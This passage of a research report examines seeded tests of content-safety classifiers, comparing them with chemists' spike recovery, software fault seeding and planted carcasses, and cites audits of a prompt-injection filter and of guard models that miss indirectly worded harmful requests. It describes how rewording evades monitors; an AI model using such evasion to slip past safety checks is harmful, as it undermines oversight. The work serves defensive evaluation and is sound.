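Samples with the same label can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) planted wrong citations in legal documents and tested whether language models could spot them. Recall was uniformly high on the easy errors. Depending on the model, recall in a set of court opinions fell to 74–93% on medium-difficulty errors and 37–61% on hard ones, which named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it. A tester who planted mostly easy errors would greatly overestimate how many hard errors these models would catch.

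Who or what writes the seeds can matter just as much. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), language models of several sizes produced flawed training examples for a judge to catch. When the flaw was a contradiction of the source text, a 14-billion-parameter judge caught 20% of the examples from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 89% of those from an 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model may often have failed to produce the intended flaw, in which case some of the apparent misses were correct verdicts, but the measured recovery rate still varied with the writer within a single category.

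A tester can subdivide categories by difficulty or by author, but each subdivision needs enough seeds of its own. Subtlety is also hard to correct for, because the subtlest native positives are the least likely to be among the confirmed catches.

The seeds may omit some kinds of harm. Suppose users send 200 harmful requests in a language the tester never considered, and the classifier catches 40. The operator has no recovery rate for that language, and using the 90% measured in other languages gives an estimate of only 44. From the 40 catches, the tester can at least see that the seeds omit this language and add some. If the classifier catches none of the 200, the estimate is zero at any recovery rate. Seeds in that language could then reveal that the classifier misses such requests, but not how many of them users send.

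### Positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which some examples have positive labels and the rest have none. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to extend a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The database's entries served as positive examples, but no one had compiled a list of proteins that did not belong in it.

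They assumed that the labelled positives were "selected completely at random," meaning that every positive example had the same chance of receiving a label. If *y* = 1 marks a positive example, *s* = 1 a labelled one, and *x* stands for an example's features, the assumption is

*p*(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 1) = *p*(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1) = *c*

Here *c* is the share of positives that have labels, and prevalence is the labelled share of all examples divided by *c*. The recovery correction has the same form. If the 900 confirmed catches are the labelled examples, *c* is native recall, and prevalence is 0.0009 / 0.9 = 0.001.

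The division follows from the definition of *c*, but *c* is hard to estimate. Elkan and Noto train a classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then average its scores on held-out labelled examples. On artificial data in which they had labelled a random fifth of the positives, 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2. The method would not work on a safety classifier's catches, because these are not a random sample of harmful inputs. Seeds provide an estimate of *c* from outside the traffic, but that estimate also depends on how the seeds were selected.

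Bekker and Davis (2018) state in their survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, the share of them that a classifier catches estimates its recall. A seeded test uses the same reasoning, with seeds as the labelled positives. The correction requires only equal detectability, for which random selection is sufficient but not necessary. Seeds written only in English are not a random sample of harmful inputs in many languages, but the recovery rate will still be right if the classifier does equally well in all of them.

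Elkan and Noto point out that a set of known positives gathered separately from the unlabelled data is not enough on its own to estimate prevalence. Its size reflects only how many examples someone collected. Seeds have the same limitation, and the recovery correction avoids it only because reviewers count the confirmed catches in the traffic itself.

Random selection is often unrealistic. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the labelled examples may be the ones that were easier to obtain or "more obviously positive." Seeds are often chosen for these reasons. A weaker assumption, "selected at random," allows the chance of selection to depend on an example's recorded features. If researchers know how selection depends on those features, they can compensate for it, but they cannot compensate for features that nobody recorded. One simple way to compensate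 is to correct each category separately.

Bekker and Davis also describe a technique much like seeding, in which researchers hide some known positives, called spies, among the unlabelled examples and score everything together. They then treat any unlabelled example that scores below every spy as reliably negative. An operator could use seeds in the same way to decide which inputs are not worth reading. But some real harmful inputs may score lower than every seed, and the operator would then discard the misses that the seeds failed to represent.

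### Carrying error rates to another population

Statisticians call this a problem of transport, or applying a result from one population to another. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares several ways of doing this for medical tests. One is to assume that the test's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) are the same in both populations. Another is to assume that the chance of a positive result being right is the same in both, and likewise for a negative result. The recovery correction requires sensitivity to be the same in both populations. This is usually the more reasonable assumption for a safety classifier, since precision changes with the prevalence of harm even if nothing else does.

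It is still a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues rely on it for language-model judges and justify it by the common practice of using the same judge, with the same instructions, on both the labelled and the new data. An unchanged classifier can still catch 98% of explicit requests and 82% of indirect ones, so this justification is not enough for seeds. Lee and colleagues recognise that length and style may affect verdicts, and they discuss a version of the assumption that allows for such factors.

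*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed Lee and colleagues' finding that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays accurate when the share of positives changes. When that share in the labelled data was varied from 30% to 70%, the estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points. But the experiment did not test positives that were harder to recognise, which is the main worry with seeds.

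When nobody reviews the flags, the false positive rate must also be the same where the correction is applied as where it was measured. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in chatbots' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's combined score for precision and recall was 0.92 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the chatbots. Each rate came from only 20 to 38 answers, and a test for differences among the six was not statistically significant, so chance may explain part of the range. The reference labels also came from another language model. Even so, a false positive rate measured on one product is a poor basis for correcting results from another.

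A tester can check for problems by comparing recovery rates for seeds from different sources. If archived, expert-written and model-generated seeds on the same subject give rates of 95%, 88% and 70%, there is little reason to think the rate for native positives will match their average. Similar rates would be more encouraging, but seeds from all three sources could still be easier to catch than the harmful samples in real traffic. Fiedler likewise argues that finding no clear difference in a judge's accuracy on two models is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates between them.

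### Reporting a range

Since *R_n* is unknown, an operator can calculate the total for several values of *R_n* / *R_s*. Medical statisticians use the same approach. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) handles the risk that error rates in a validation study differ from those in the main study by adding a parameter for the difference, which is zero if the rates match. Researchers choose a value for it and then estimate their results on that basis. For 900 confirmed catches and a recovery rate of 90%, the results are:

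| *R_n* / *R_s* | Native recall | Total harmful inputs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 94.5% | 952 | 52 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 1,111 | 211 |
| 0.80 | 72% | 1,250 | 350 |
| 0.67 | 60% | 1,500 | 600 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 2,000 | 1,100 |

If the operator thinks the ratio is between 0.8 and 1, the estimated total is between 1,000 and 1,250 harmful inputs. Allowing for chance in the choice of 200 seeds widens this range to about 960 to 1,320. The total cannot be lower than the 900 inputs reviewers have confirmed, but it has no comparable upper limit, because the classifier may be missing any number of harmful inputs that are unlike the seeds.

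Such a range is itself a guess. An operator who picks 0.8 as the lower end may have no better evidence for it than for 0.5, and can choose a narrow range to get a reassuring answer. Readers may also mistake the range for a confidence interval, although nobody knows how often ranges chosen this way contain the true value. These problems are worse for a single corrected total, which assumes the ratio is exactly 1.

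One response is to publish the value of the unknown quantity at which a conclusion would fail. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) recommends this for a different check, which uses successful appeals to test a platform's claims about how often it wrongly removes posts. In its hypothetical example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures rather than admissions of error, but the platform has still missed its target unless goodwill gestures made up more than 36.2% of the reversals. Readers can judge whether that is believable without anyone having to guess the true share.

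The same approach works for seeds. Suppose an operator with 900 catches and a recovery rate of 90% claims there were fewer than 1,200 harmful inputs. That is true only if native recall is above 75%, which means the classifier must catch native positives at more than 83% of the rate at which it catches seeds. A claim of fewer than 1,050 would require more than 95%, and would be much easier to doubt.

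Confirmed user reports can also narrow the range. If users report 200 harmful inputs that the classifier missed, and reviewers confirm them, there were at least 1,100 harmful inputs. Native recall is then at most 82%, and the ratio is at most 0.91. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports set such a limit even when few users report misses, provided that reviewers judge the reports by the same policy and evidence.

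If harm is common, the operator can measure native recall on a random sample. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did this with 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. The moderation service had flagged 22% of the posts that most human annotators judged unsafe, although 84% of its flags in a separate sample were correct. If a seeded test of that service gave a recovery rate of 90%, the ratio would be about 0.25, far below any value in the table. Part of the gap could exist because the annotators defined harm more broadly than Bluesky does.

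Measured recall can also be too high, because people overlook harmful items that the classifier missed. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

A ratio measured on one type of content or in one setting may also not apply to another. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an error rate measured across several policy areas, markets and languages bounds only the average, and the rate in any one of them could be much higher. An operator who has measured the ratio for hate speech in English would need separate evidence before using it for weapons requests in Arabic.

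## How have other fields handled recovery corrections?

People planted known items to estimate what a search misses long before safety classifiers existed. Chemists add measured amounts of a substance to samples of food and water, software engineers have deliberately put faults in programs, and biologists lay out dead animals for survey teams to find. Each field has had to decide how far to trust the resulting correction, and chemists have written detailed rules for it.

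### Spiking a sample

To measure a pesticide in spinach, a laboratory has to extract it from the leaves into a simple solution that an instrument can analyse. Some of the pesticide stays in the leaves, so the reading is too low. To find out how much is lost, a chemist can add a known amount of the pesticide (the spike) to a second portion of the same spinach and put both portions through the whole procedure.

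Suppose the plain portion gives a reading of 0.60 milligrams per kilogram, and a portion spiked with 1.00 more gives 1.40. The spike raised the reading by 0.80, so the recovery is 80%, and the corrected result for the plain portion is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 milligrams per kilogram. Subtracting the plain reading is necessary because the spinach already contained some pesticide. With pesticide-free spinach, the spiked portion alone would give the recovery.

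In *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, written for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999) explain when this correction is valid. Their main condition, the chemists' version of equal detectability, is that the spike must behave quantitatively in the same way as the "native" substance already in the food.

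A chemist has an advantage over someone testing a filter, because the spike is the same compound as the native pesticide. The procedure may still extract less of the native residue, because some of it may have bonded chemically to the plant tissue, while a spike added in the laboratory is only loosely attached. If the procedure extracts 80% of the spike but only 60% of the native residue, the actual concentration in the example spinach was 1.00 milligrams per kilogram. The correction raised the result from 0.60 to 0.75, which is less than half of the increase needed.

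The European Commission's guidance for official laboratories, *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, also warns that residues from actual use of a pesticide ("incurred" residues) may be extracted less efficiently than spikes. To learn more about the difference, it suggests analysing samples with incurred residues under varying conditions.

More sophisticated spikes do not fully solve the problem. According to Thompson and colleagues, the best spike is a version of the substance in which some atoms have been replaced with those of a different isotope, so that an instrument can tell it from the native substance within a single portion. This works very well for traces of metal, because strong reagents can destroy the food and turn all the metal, native and added, into the same simple ions, but those reagents would also destroy a pesticide.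 The European Commission accordingly notes that labelled spikes can correct for losses later in the procedure but not for incomplete extraction of incurred residues.

A cheaper option is an internal standard, a related chemical that stands in for the one being measured. Laboratories use it when they test for many substances at once or cannot buy a pure sample of the right one. Because the two chemicals have different properties, the standard's recovery may be higher or lower than that of the substance being measured, so the corrected result may be too high or too low. Harmful seeds are more like internal standards than like true spikes. A seed that asks for help with a poison is related to the requests that users send, but it is a different text and may be easier or harder to catch.

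### What the method cannot extract

Recovery also depends on the food and on how much of the substance it contains. A rate measured in one vegetable may not apply to another, and Thompson and colleagues point out that even two specimens of beef liver may differ. At very low concentrations, nearly all of a substance may stick to the food or to the walls of the glassware, leaving recovery close to zero. Once those surfaces are full, any more of the substance stays in solution, so recovery rises and may become almost complete at high concentrations. A chemist who spiked samples only at a high concentration could therefore overestimate recovery at low ones.

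If part of the native substance is bound too tightly for the procedure to extract, Thompson and colleagues say that chemists cannot validly compensate for that part with any recovery rate and should not try. The certificate should state that the result covers only the "available" substance.

The same caveat applies when a filter never catches some kind of request and the seeds don't include that kind. The corrected count then covers only the kinds the filter can recognise, and should be reported that way.

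Chemists can avoid the question by using what they call an empirical method, which defines the quantity of interest as whatever the specified procedure measures, so there is nothing to correct. Results are comparable as long as every laboratory follows the same procedure. The equivalent for a filter would be to define harmful traffic as whatever the current version of the filter flags. That would be good enough for comparing two months under an unchanged filter, but figures from before and after an update would not be comparable.

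### The case for and against correcting

Thompson and colleagues recommend correcting results unless the method is empirical, a legal or contractual limit was based on uncorrected results, or recovery is already close to 100%. Either way, the laboratory should state whether it has corrected a result, by how much and how it derived the correction, so that readers can convert between corrected and uncorrected values.

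The main argument for correcting is that an analysis is meant to find out how much of a substance is really there. If one laboratory recovers 60% and another recovers 90%, the second laboratory's uncorrected result for the same spinach will be 50% higher. The difference can grow if some laboratories correct and others do not.

Spikes are often easier to extract than the substance already in the food, so a corrected result is still too low, though closer to the truth than the raw result. The same is true when seeds are easier to catch than native positives. A more serious problem with correcting is that recovery varies between foods and concentrations, so the chosen rate may be the wrong one. Small corrections can also make a result less accurate. If the measured recovery is 97% with an uncertainty of 5 points, the missing 3% may be chance, and dividing by 0.97 could move the result away from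 the truth.

The objection about uncertainty needs more care. Suppose the reading itself has a relative uncertainty of 3% and the recovery rate one of 8%. The corrected result combines the two, as the corrected count of harmful inputs did in an earlier section:

√(3%² + 8%²) ≈ 8.5%

Correcting for recovery makes the stated uncertainty almost three times larger, and some chemists worry that such figures would undermine confidence in food enforcement. Thompson and colleagues reply that the uncorrected result's 3% uncertainty is misleading because it leaves out the known loss. At a recovery of about 70%, a laboratory that does not correct should add an uncertainty of nearly 20% of the result. Even then, the true value would lie near the top of the stated range. An operator who publishes 900 confirmed catches as the amount of harmful traffic likewise leaves out what the classifier missed.

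AOAC International, an association that publishes standard methods for testing food, accepted the scientific principles in the IUPAC guidelines but disagreed that laboratories should correct results as a general policy. A footnote to the guidelines' recommendations records its dissent without giving reasons. In its guide to spiking water samples (D5810), ASTM International, another standards body, also advises against using spike recoveries to correct results.

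### Checking a method and correcting its results

Chemists use recovery, as filter testers do, both to check that a method still works and to correct its results. Thompson and colleagues say correction requires more extensive and detailed data than checking does. They recommend that a laboratory measure recovery thoroughly, over a wide range of foods and concentrations, when it first validates a method. In routine work, the laboratory would then spike samples only to confirm that the method still behaves as it did during validation.

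To estimate the uncertainty in a recovery rate, Thompson and colleagues suggest testing at least ten diverse samples and using the spread between their recovery rates as the main part of that uncertainty. Repeating the test on one specimen of liver shows how consistent the laboratory is, but gives little indication of the recovery rate in liver from another animal.

This could make a large difference for a filter. Suppose an operator plants 500 seeds in each of ten products, and the ten recovery rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Treating all 5,000 seeds as one sample gives a standard error of 0.4 points. But if the operator uses the 90% average for an eleventh product, an error of 6 points would not be unusual.

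For routine checks, the EU guidance requires every batch to include recovery tests for at least a tenth of the pesticides that the laboratory looks for, and never fewer than five. The laboratory rotates through the others, testing each at least once a year. If one of these fails, the laboratory must treat all its results for that pesticide since the last satisfactory test as potentially wrong. Similarly, if an operator tests a filter's recovery for fraud in January and June and finds that it has fallen sharply by June, the operator should doubt every fraud count in between.

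### When EU laboratories correct

The European Commission takes a middle position on correction. In the edition of the guidance that took effect in January 2024, laboratories do not have to adjust a result if the average bias is below 20% and the method's uncertainty stays within a default of 50%. Above 20%, they may multiply the result by 100 / recovery. They can take the recovery from the original validation, from later routine checks or from spikes in the same batch, depending on which is most reliable for that pesticide and food. (A newer edition came out in late 2025, according to INC's *EU* (2026), a bulletin from a trade body for nuts and dried fruit, so the threshold may have changed.)

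Correcting for recovery can change whether a food sample passes a legal limit. EU authorities treat a sample as over the limit only if the result is still too high after they subtract the uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1.0 milligrams per kilogram, the reading is 1.8, the uncertainty is 50% and the recovery is 75%, which is within the 70% to 120% that the guidance normally requires of a method. Without a correction, subtracting the uncertainty from 1.8 leaves 0.9, so the sample passes. With a correction, the result is 1.8 / 0.75 = 2.4, and subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.2, so the sample fails. The guidance permits a correction for this 25% bias but does not require one.

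*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, leaves some of this discretion in place. It is meant to make the guidance's principles on reporting and interpreting results binding. But it requires authorities to take account of the correction for recovery "if necessary" when they judge compliance, without specifying when it is necessary.

The guidance also offers laboratories ways to avoid a separate correction. One is standard addition, in which the chemist divides the sample into at least three portions, leaves one alone and adds increasing amounts of the pesticide to the others. Suppose the readings are 0.60 with nothing added, 1.40 with 1.00 added and 2.20 with 2.00 added. The reading rises by 0.80 for every 1.00 added, so a reading of 0.60 corresponds to 0.75. The answer is the same as before, but the recovery now comes from the sample being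 measured, and the chemist can use the three points to check whether it is steady across concentrations. Tightly bound residues remain a problem because the added pesticide is not bound to the sample.

A 20% tolerance would be a poor rule for safety classifiers. If a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful inputs, the recovery rate is 90% and the bias is 10%, so an operator following the EU rule could report the 900 confirmed catches without correction. That is a tolerable estimate of the total, but it implies that the classifier missed nothing when it missed 100 inputs. Food inspectors want to know the total amount of pesticide and have little interest in how much the instrument failed to detect, whereas safety teams often care most about what the classifier missed.

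### Faults planted in software

Harlan Mills, at IBM, suggested around 1970 that programmers could estimate the number of faults in a program by adding some of their own. The idea came from methods for counting animals and fish. The Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977) works through an example. A program has 80 original faults, a number nobody knows, and someone inserts 20 more. A tester who doesn't know which are which finds 25 faults, 6 of them seeded.

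The tester has found 6 of 20 seeded faults, or 30%, and 19 original ones. If original faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the program had about 19 / 0.3 = 63 of them. The true number is 80, and the error is due entirely to chance. If 5 of the 25 faults found had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105. Finding 3 or 7 would also be unsurprising and would give estimates of 147 or 51, so 20 seeds are far too few for a useful answer.

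The more serious difficulty is that some faults are harder to find than others. According to the report, the assumption that all faults are equally hard to find "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland." There was little hard data at the time, but the general impression was that any tester would find some faults quickly, while others were hard for everyone to find. A fault might be hard to find because of the type of instruction involved, its place in the program, or another fault that hides it.

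If the difficulty of finding a fault lies in the fault itself, the method tends to underestimate the number of faults, because in practice testers can reach only the easier ones, and the estimate covers only those. In chemists' terms, these are the available faults. The report also considers models that sort faults into categories of difficulty, much as an operator can make separate corrections for explicit and indirect requests. These models require that anyone who finds a fault can tell which category it belongs to.

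### A ratio between the two detection rates

Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) model the possible mismatch between real and seeded faults with a ratio, *θ*, which is the rate at which testers find a real fault divided by the rate at which they find a seeded one. If *θ* is 1, the two are equally easy to find. If it is 0.5, a real fault still in the program is half as likely as a seeded one to turn up in the next hour of testing. Testers remove each fault as soon as they find it, and the model assumes the repairs introduce no new ones.

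In simulations with 400 real faults and 100 seeded ones, Yip and colleagues calculated what happens when someone assumes the wrong ratio. These are the average estimates for a person who assumes that *θ* is 1:

| True *θ* | Estimate after finding half of the seeds | Estimate after finding 90% of the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 238 | 304 |
| 1 | 406 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 525 | 431 |

When real faults were half as easy to find as the seeded ones, the estimate was far too low. With half the seeds found, only 2% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. With 90% found, the estimate was closer to the true value, but the intervals were narrower and almost none contained it.

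The estimates improve with more testing because the testers keep searching the same program. Under the model, when they have found half of the seeded faults, they have found about 29% of the real ones, so the recovery rate for real faults is 59% of the rate for seeds. When they have found 90% of the seeds, they have found about 68% of the real faults, and the ratio rises to 76%. If they searched for long enough, they would find every fault and the two rates would be equal. A filter normally reads each input only once, so the gap between *R_n* and *R_s* does not close in this way.

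Yip and colleagues also tried to estimate *θ* and the number of faults together, which is possible because discoveries slow down as the faults run out. If testers have found nearly all the seeds but keep finding new real faults at a steady pace, the real ones must be harder to find. The method needed a lot of data. When testing stopped after half of the seeds had been found, it failed to produce an estimate in about 44% of simulations. With 70% of the seeds found and a true *θ* of 0.5, it failed in 28%, and the remaining estimates of the number of faults averaged 350 with a standard deviation of 114. When the researchers supplied the correct *θ*, the average was 402 and the standard deviation was 44.

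They therefore advise getting the ratio from an outside source, or making the seeds as similar to real faults as possible so that the ratio can be assumed to be 1. For a filter, that assumption can be checked only with outside information, such as human labels on a sample of real traffic, because an ordinary seeded test doesn't produce a declining rate of discovery that could be used to estimate how native positives compare with seeds.

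### Planted carcasses

To estimate how many birds and bats a wind farm kills, biologists send people to search for carcasses below the turbines. The searchers find too few because scavengers remove some carcasses before the search and the searchers miss others. To measure both losses, the biologists place additional carcasses at recorded locations without telling the searchers.

Suppose they plant 50 carcasses, and 30 are still there on the day of the search. The searchers find 21 of the 30. Then 60% of the carcasses last until the search and the searchers spot 70% of those, for an overall recovery of 42%. If the searchers also find 12 bats that the turbines killed, the estimated total is 12 / (0.60 × 0.70), or about 29. (These numbers are invented, and a real calculation is more complicated because the bats died on different days and some have had longer to disappear.)

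Separating the two rates is useful because they have different causes. More frequent searches would reduce losses to scavengers, while shorter grass or trained dogs would help searchers find more of what remains. The same applies to the layers of a filter. If 20 of 200 seeds never reach the classifier and it misses 9 of the other 180, the operator would do better to repair the routing than to retrain the model.

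Dead bats are hard to obtain in large numbers, so trials often use mice or small birds, the same compromise chemists make with an internal standard. If scavengers leave only 60% of planted mice but 80% of dead bats, the correct total in the example is 12 / (0.80 × 0.70), or about 21, and using mice inflates the estimate by a third. If scavengers preferred bats, the estimate would be too low. Planting too many carcasses could also change the result, since it might attract scavengers or leave them with more than they can eat. Operators face a similar problem when a burst of seeds from one account triggers stricter treatment.

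### What carries over to content filters

The chemists' split between a thorough study and a routine check suits safety filters. One study with varied seeds and hosts can supply the rate used for correction, and a small, crude set of seeds is enough for the daily check.

Testers could also copy the practice of spiking at several concentrations. A harmful passage of 50 words may be easy to catch by itself but much harder to catch in a document of 20,000 words. Testers could plant the same passages in short, medium and very long documents to see whether recovery falls as the harmful share shrinks. Using only short documents could overstate the classifier's recall on longer ones.

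Thompson and colleagues allow a laboratory to assume that its recovery rate still applies to its samples in general, as long as its routine spikes stay within their usual limits. An operator cannot make the same assumption because, while a pesticide's structure does not change when laboratories learn to detect it, users may respond to the filter by changing what they send.

Suppose 1,000 users each send one harmful request. The filter blocks 900, and seeds also give a recovery rate of 90%, so the correction is exactly right. Now suppose 300 of the blocked users reword their requests and try again, and half of these get through. The filter has now caught 900 + 150 = 1,050 of 1,300 harmful inputs, so native recall has fallen to 81%. The seeds still give 90% because nobody rewords them after a block. The corrected total is 1,050 / 0.9 = 1,167, so the operator estimates 117 misses when there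 are 250.

A tester can imitate some of this by rewording blocked seeds and resending them, but would have to know how many real users try again and how skilled they are at rewording. The operator's logs may show the blocked attempts, but the successful ones are in the unflagged stream, which nobody reviews.

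## Are planted samples caught as often as real harmful inputs?

The direct test is to run planted samples and a random sample of real harmful inputs through the same filter and compare the two detection rates. Harmful inputs are usually too rare to collect such a random sample, so most of the evidence comes from studies that compare one kind of test item with another. One classifier, for example, flagged 99% of a set of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 40% when they were worded indirectly. The recovery rate for planted samples could therefore be far too high or far too low as an estimate of recall on real inputs, depending on which wording the tester plants and which one users prefer.

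### One filter, several sources

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* is an audit of CASCADE, a filter for AI agents that use outside tools. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. It applies hand-written rules, compares each text with a set of examples, and then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers, who built CASCADE themselves, ran it on 5,000 texts in August 2026 and kept the verdict on each one. They counted a referral as a catch. These are the results for the 3,479 malicious texts:

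| Source | Texts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 737 | 86.2% |
| Transformed | 1,708 | 1,657 | 97.0% |
| Synthetic | 830 | 829 | 99.9% |
| Five small groups | 86 | 74 | 86.0% |
| Total | 3,479 | 3,297 | 94.8% |

The overall recall of 94.8% is an average weighted by the number of texts from each source, which the researchers chose. If they had generated twice as many transformed and synthetic texts, the same filter would have scored about 96.1%. The estimated number of misses depends even more on the choice of source. An operator with 900 confirmed catches would estimate 144 misses using the recall on original texts, 50 using the overall recall and one using the recall on synthetic texts.

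The names of the sources are somewhat misleading. The transformed texts and all but four of the synthetic texts consist of a fixed introduction followed by another text, which was nearly always already in the set. The 826 synthetic texts built this way all have the same introduction, so the 99.9% is weak evidence about attacks written by a language model. The original texts are not native positives either, because the researchers took them from public collections or wrote them themselves.

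Most texts appear both alone and with an introduction. In 2,493 such pairs, CASCADE caught 86.0% of the malicious texts when they stood alone and 98.0% when they had an introduction. It caught 324 only with the introduction and 25 only without it. Both versions contained the same attack, so the introduction accounts for the difference.

In the CASCADE test, every introduction used for malicious texts contained a suspicious phrase, while harmless texts got a neutral introduction. A program that read only the introductions would catch 73% of all the malicious texts with no false alarms. CASCADE's rule engine, which has 93 patterns, caught 61% when the researchers ran it separately. Blanks, in this case harmless texts behind the suspicious introductions, would have shown how often CASCADE reacted to the introduction alone. The researchers now recommend using the same neutral introductions for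 both kinds of text.

The size of the gap also depends on the filter. The separate rule engine caught 43.5% of original texts, 73.7% of transformed ones and 54.3% of synthetic ones. The full system instead caught synthetic texts most often. A tester therefore can't use the gap between two sources on one filter to adjust the results for another.

Almost all of CASCADE's catches were referrals to a person. It blocked only 28 of the 3,479 malicious texts, and it referred 68% of all texts, including harmless ones. Of the 28 blocks, 24 came within the first 48 texts, while the software was still adjusting its thresholds. Twelve malicious texts that it blocked in this period appeared again later, and it only referred them. A tester who counted only blocks and replayed a few dozen planted samples after a restart would have measured a block rate that soon stopped applying.

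### Seeds built from the classifier's own rules

Seeds are easiest to catch when the tester builds them from the features the classifier looks for. Maiorano tested 15 rules for security monitoring software this way, creating a log entry for each rule from its first keyword, and all 15 rules fired. Maiorano calls the result self-referential and uses it only to confirm that the test software was working.

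Other prompts gave very different results. The first rules for detecting attacks on chatbots missed all 50 AdvBench prompts because they looked for set phrases from known tricks, and AdvBench contains plain requests for harmful help. The rewritten rules caught 30 of the 50 in the test software but only 15 in the live monitoring system, which could not process some of their patterns.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's fourteen planted keys, one for each format the software recognises, were also self-confirming seeds. He asks only whether the software removes secrets "matching its supported patterns," and 14 out of 14 is a fair answer to that question. But if 70% of the keys in real records have a supported format, and the software removes all of those and none of the rest, its native recall is 70%, even though its recovery rate for planted keys is 100%.

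Another test in the same paper has a similar limit. A tool for comparing two records of an agent's run located all 140 changes that Seyedkazemi Ardebili had planted, 20 of each of seven kinds. The 95% interval runs from 97.3% to 100%, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that it applies to changes made by the same generator, not to recall in the field. The paper gives counts without an interval for some other tests of whether a mechanism works as designed. Counts alone would suit self-confirming seeds in general, because readers may take an interval to mean that the result estimates something wider.

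Self-confirming seeds are harder to recognise when the classifier has no written rules. CASCADE compares each text with 561 different examples, and *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* reports that 412 of them also appeared word for word in the test set. Among malicious texts without an introduction, CASCADE caught 92.4% of those that were also examples and 83.2% of the others. Despite this difference, removing every shared text barely changed overall recall, from 94.8% to 94.9%, because most of the shared texts had no introduction, and texts without one were the hardest to catch.

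One precaution is to choose a seed writer who has read the operator's policy but has never seen the classifier's rules, examples or training data.

### Blunt and indirect wording

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much wording matters. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to produce an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two other models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people checked a sample. Karne then set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The four classifiers that read only the text flagged these shares of the harmful requests:

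| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The classifiers may have been right to let more of the indirect requests through, if those requests were milder. Karne checked this with a chatbot, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both judged at least one answer harmful.

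Karne also looked for a cause inside Qwen3Guard, in its activations, the numbers a language model computes as it reads a text. Karne measured how these numbers change, on average, when an indirect request is reworded bluntly, then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests without altering the text. This raised the share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a change measured only on harmless requests raised it to 96%, while adding a random change of the same size had no effect. This classifier apparently treats bluntness as a sign of harm. The experiment covers only one classifier, but it suggests that a filter may catch blunt seeds partly because of their tone.

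### When seeds are harder than real inputs

The same figures show that the error can go either way. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, all indirect, and the tester plants blunt seeds. Qwen3Guard catches 400 of the real requests and 99% of the seeds, so the operator estimates 404 harmful requests and four misses, but the classifier actually missed 600. Now suppose users are blunt and the tester, wanting a demanding test, plants indirect seeds. The classifier catches 990 of the 1,000 real requests but only 40% of the seeds, so the operator estimates 2,475 harmful requests and 1,485 misses, although the classifier missed only ten. Real traffic mixes blunt and indirect wording, so errors this large are unlikely.

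In the CASCADE audit, two small groups of seeds were harder to catch than the rest. The researchers wrote several groups of malicious texts from the category names in public lists of security risks. CASCADE caught 48 of 50 texts in one group, but only five of ten and three of six in two others. Its combined recall on the two harder groups was 50%, with an interval from 28% to 72%, well below the 86.2% for original texts. The same people wrote all three groups for the same purpose, so knowing that seeds are hand-written does not tell a tester whether the recall estimate will be too high or too low.

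People can also misjudge how hard a seed is for a filter to catch. Maiorano's first rules missed all 50 direct requests for help with a crime, even though these seem like the easiest to catch. The rules were looking for certain tricks, so they would have caught a larger share of requests from real users who relied on those tricks than of these plain seeds.

None of these studies includes a random sample of native positives from the filter's own traffic. They show that the recovery rate can be much higher or lower than native recall, but not how large the gap is for a particular filter in use.

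### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

A filter's miss does little harm if the chatbot's model then refuses to help. Karne therefore sampled eight replies from Gemma to every version of every request, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Recall was consistently lower on the requests that Gemma answered:

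| Classifier | Direct, refused | Direct, answered | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
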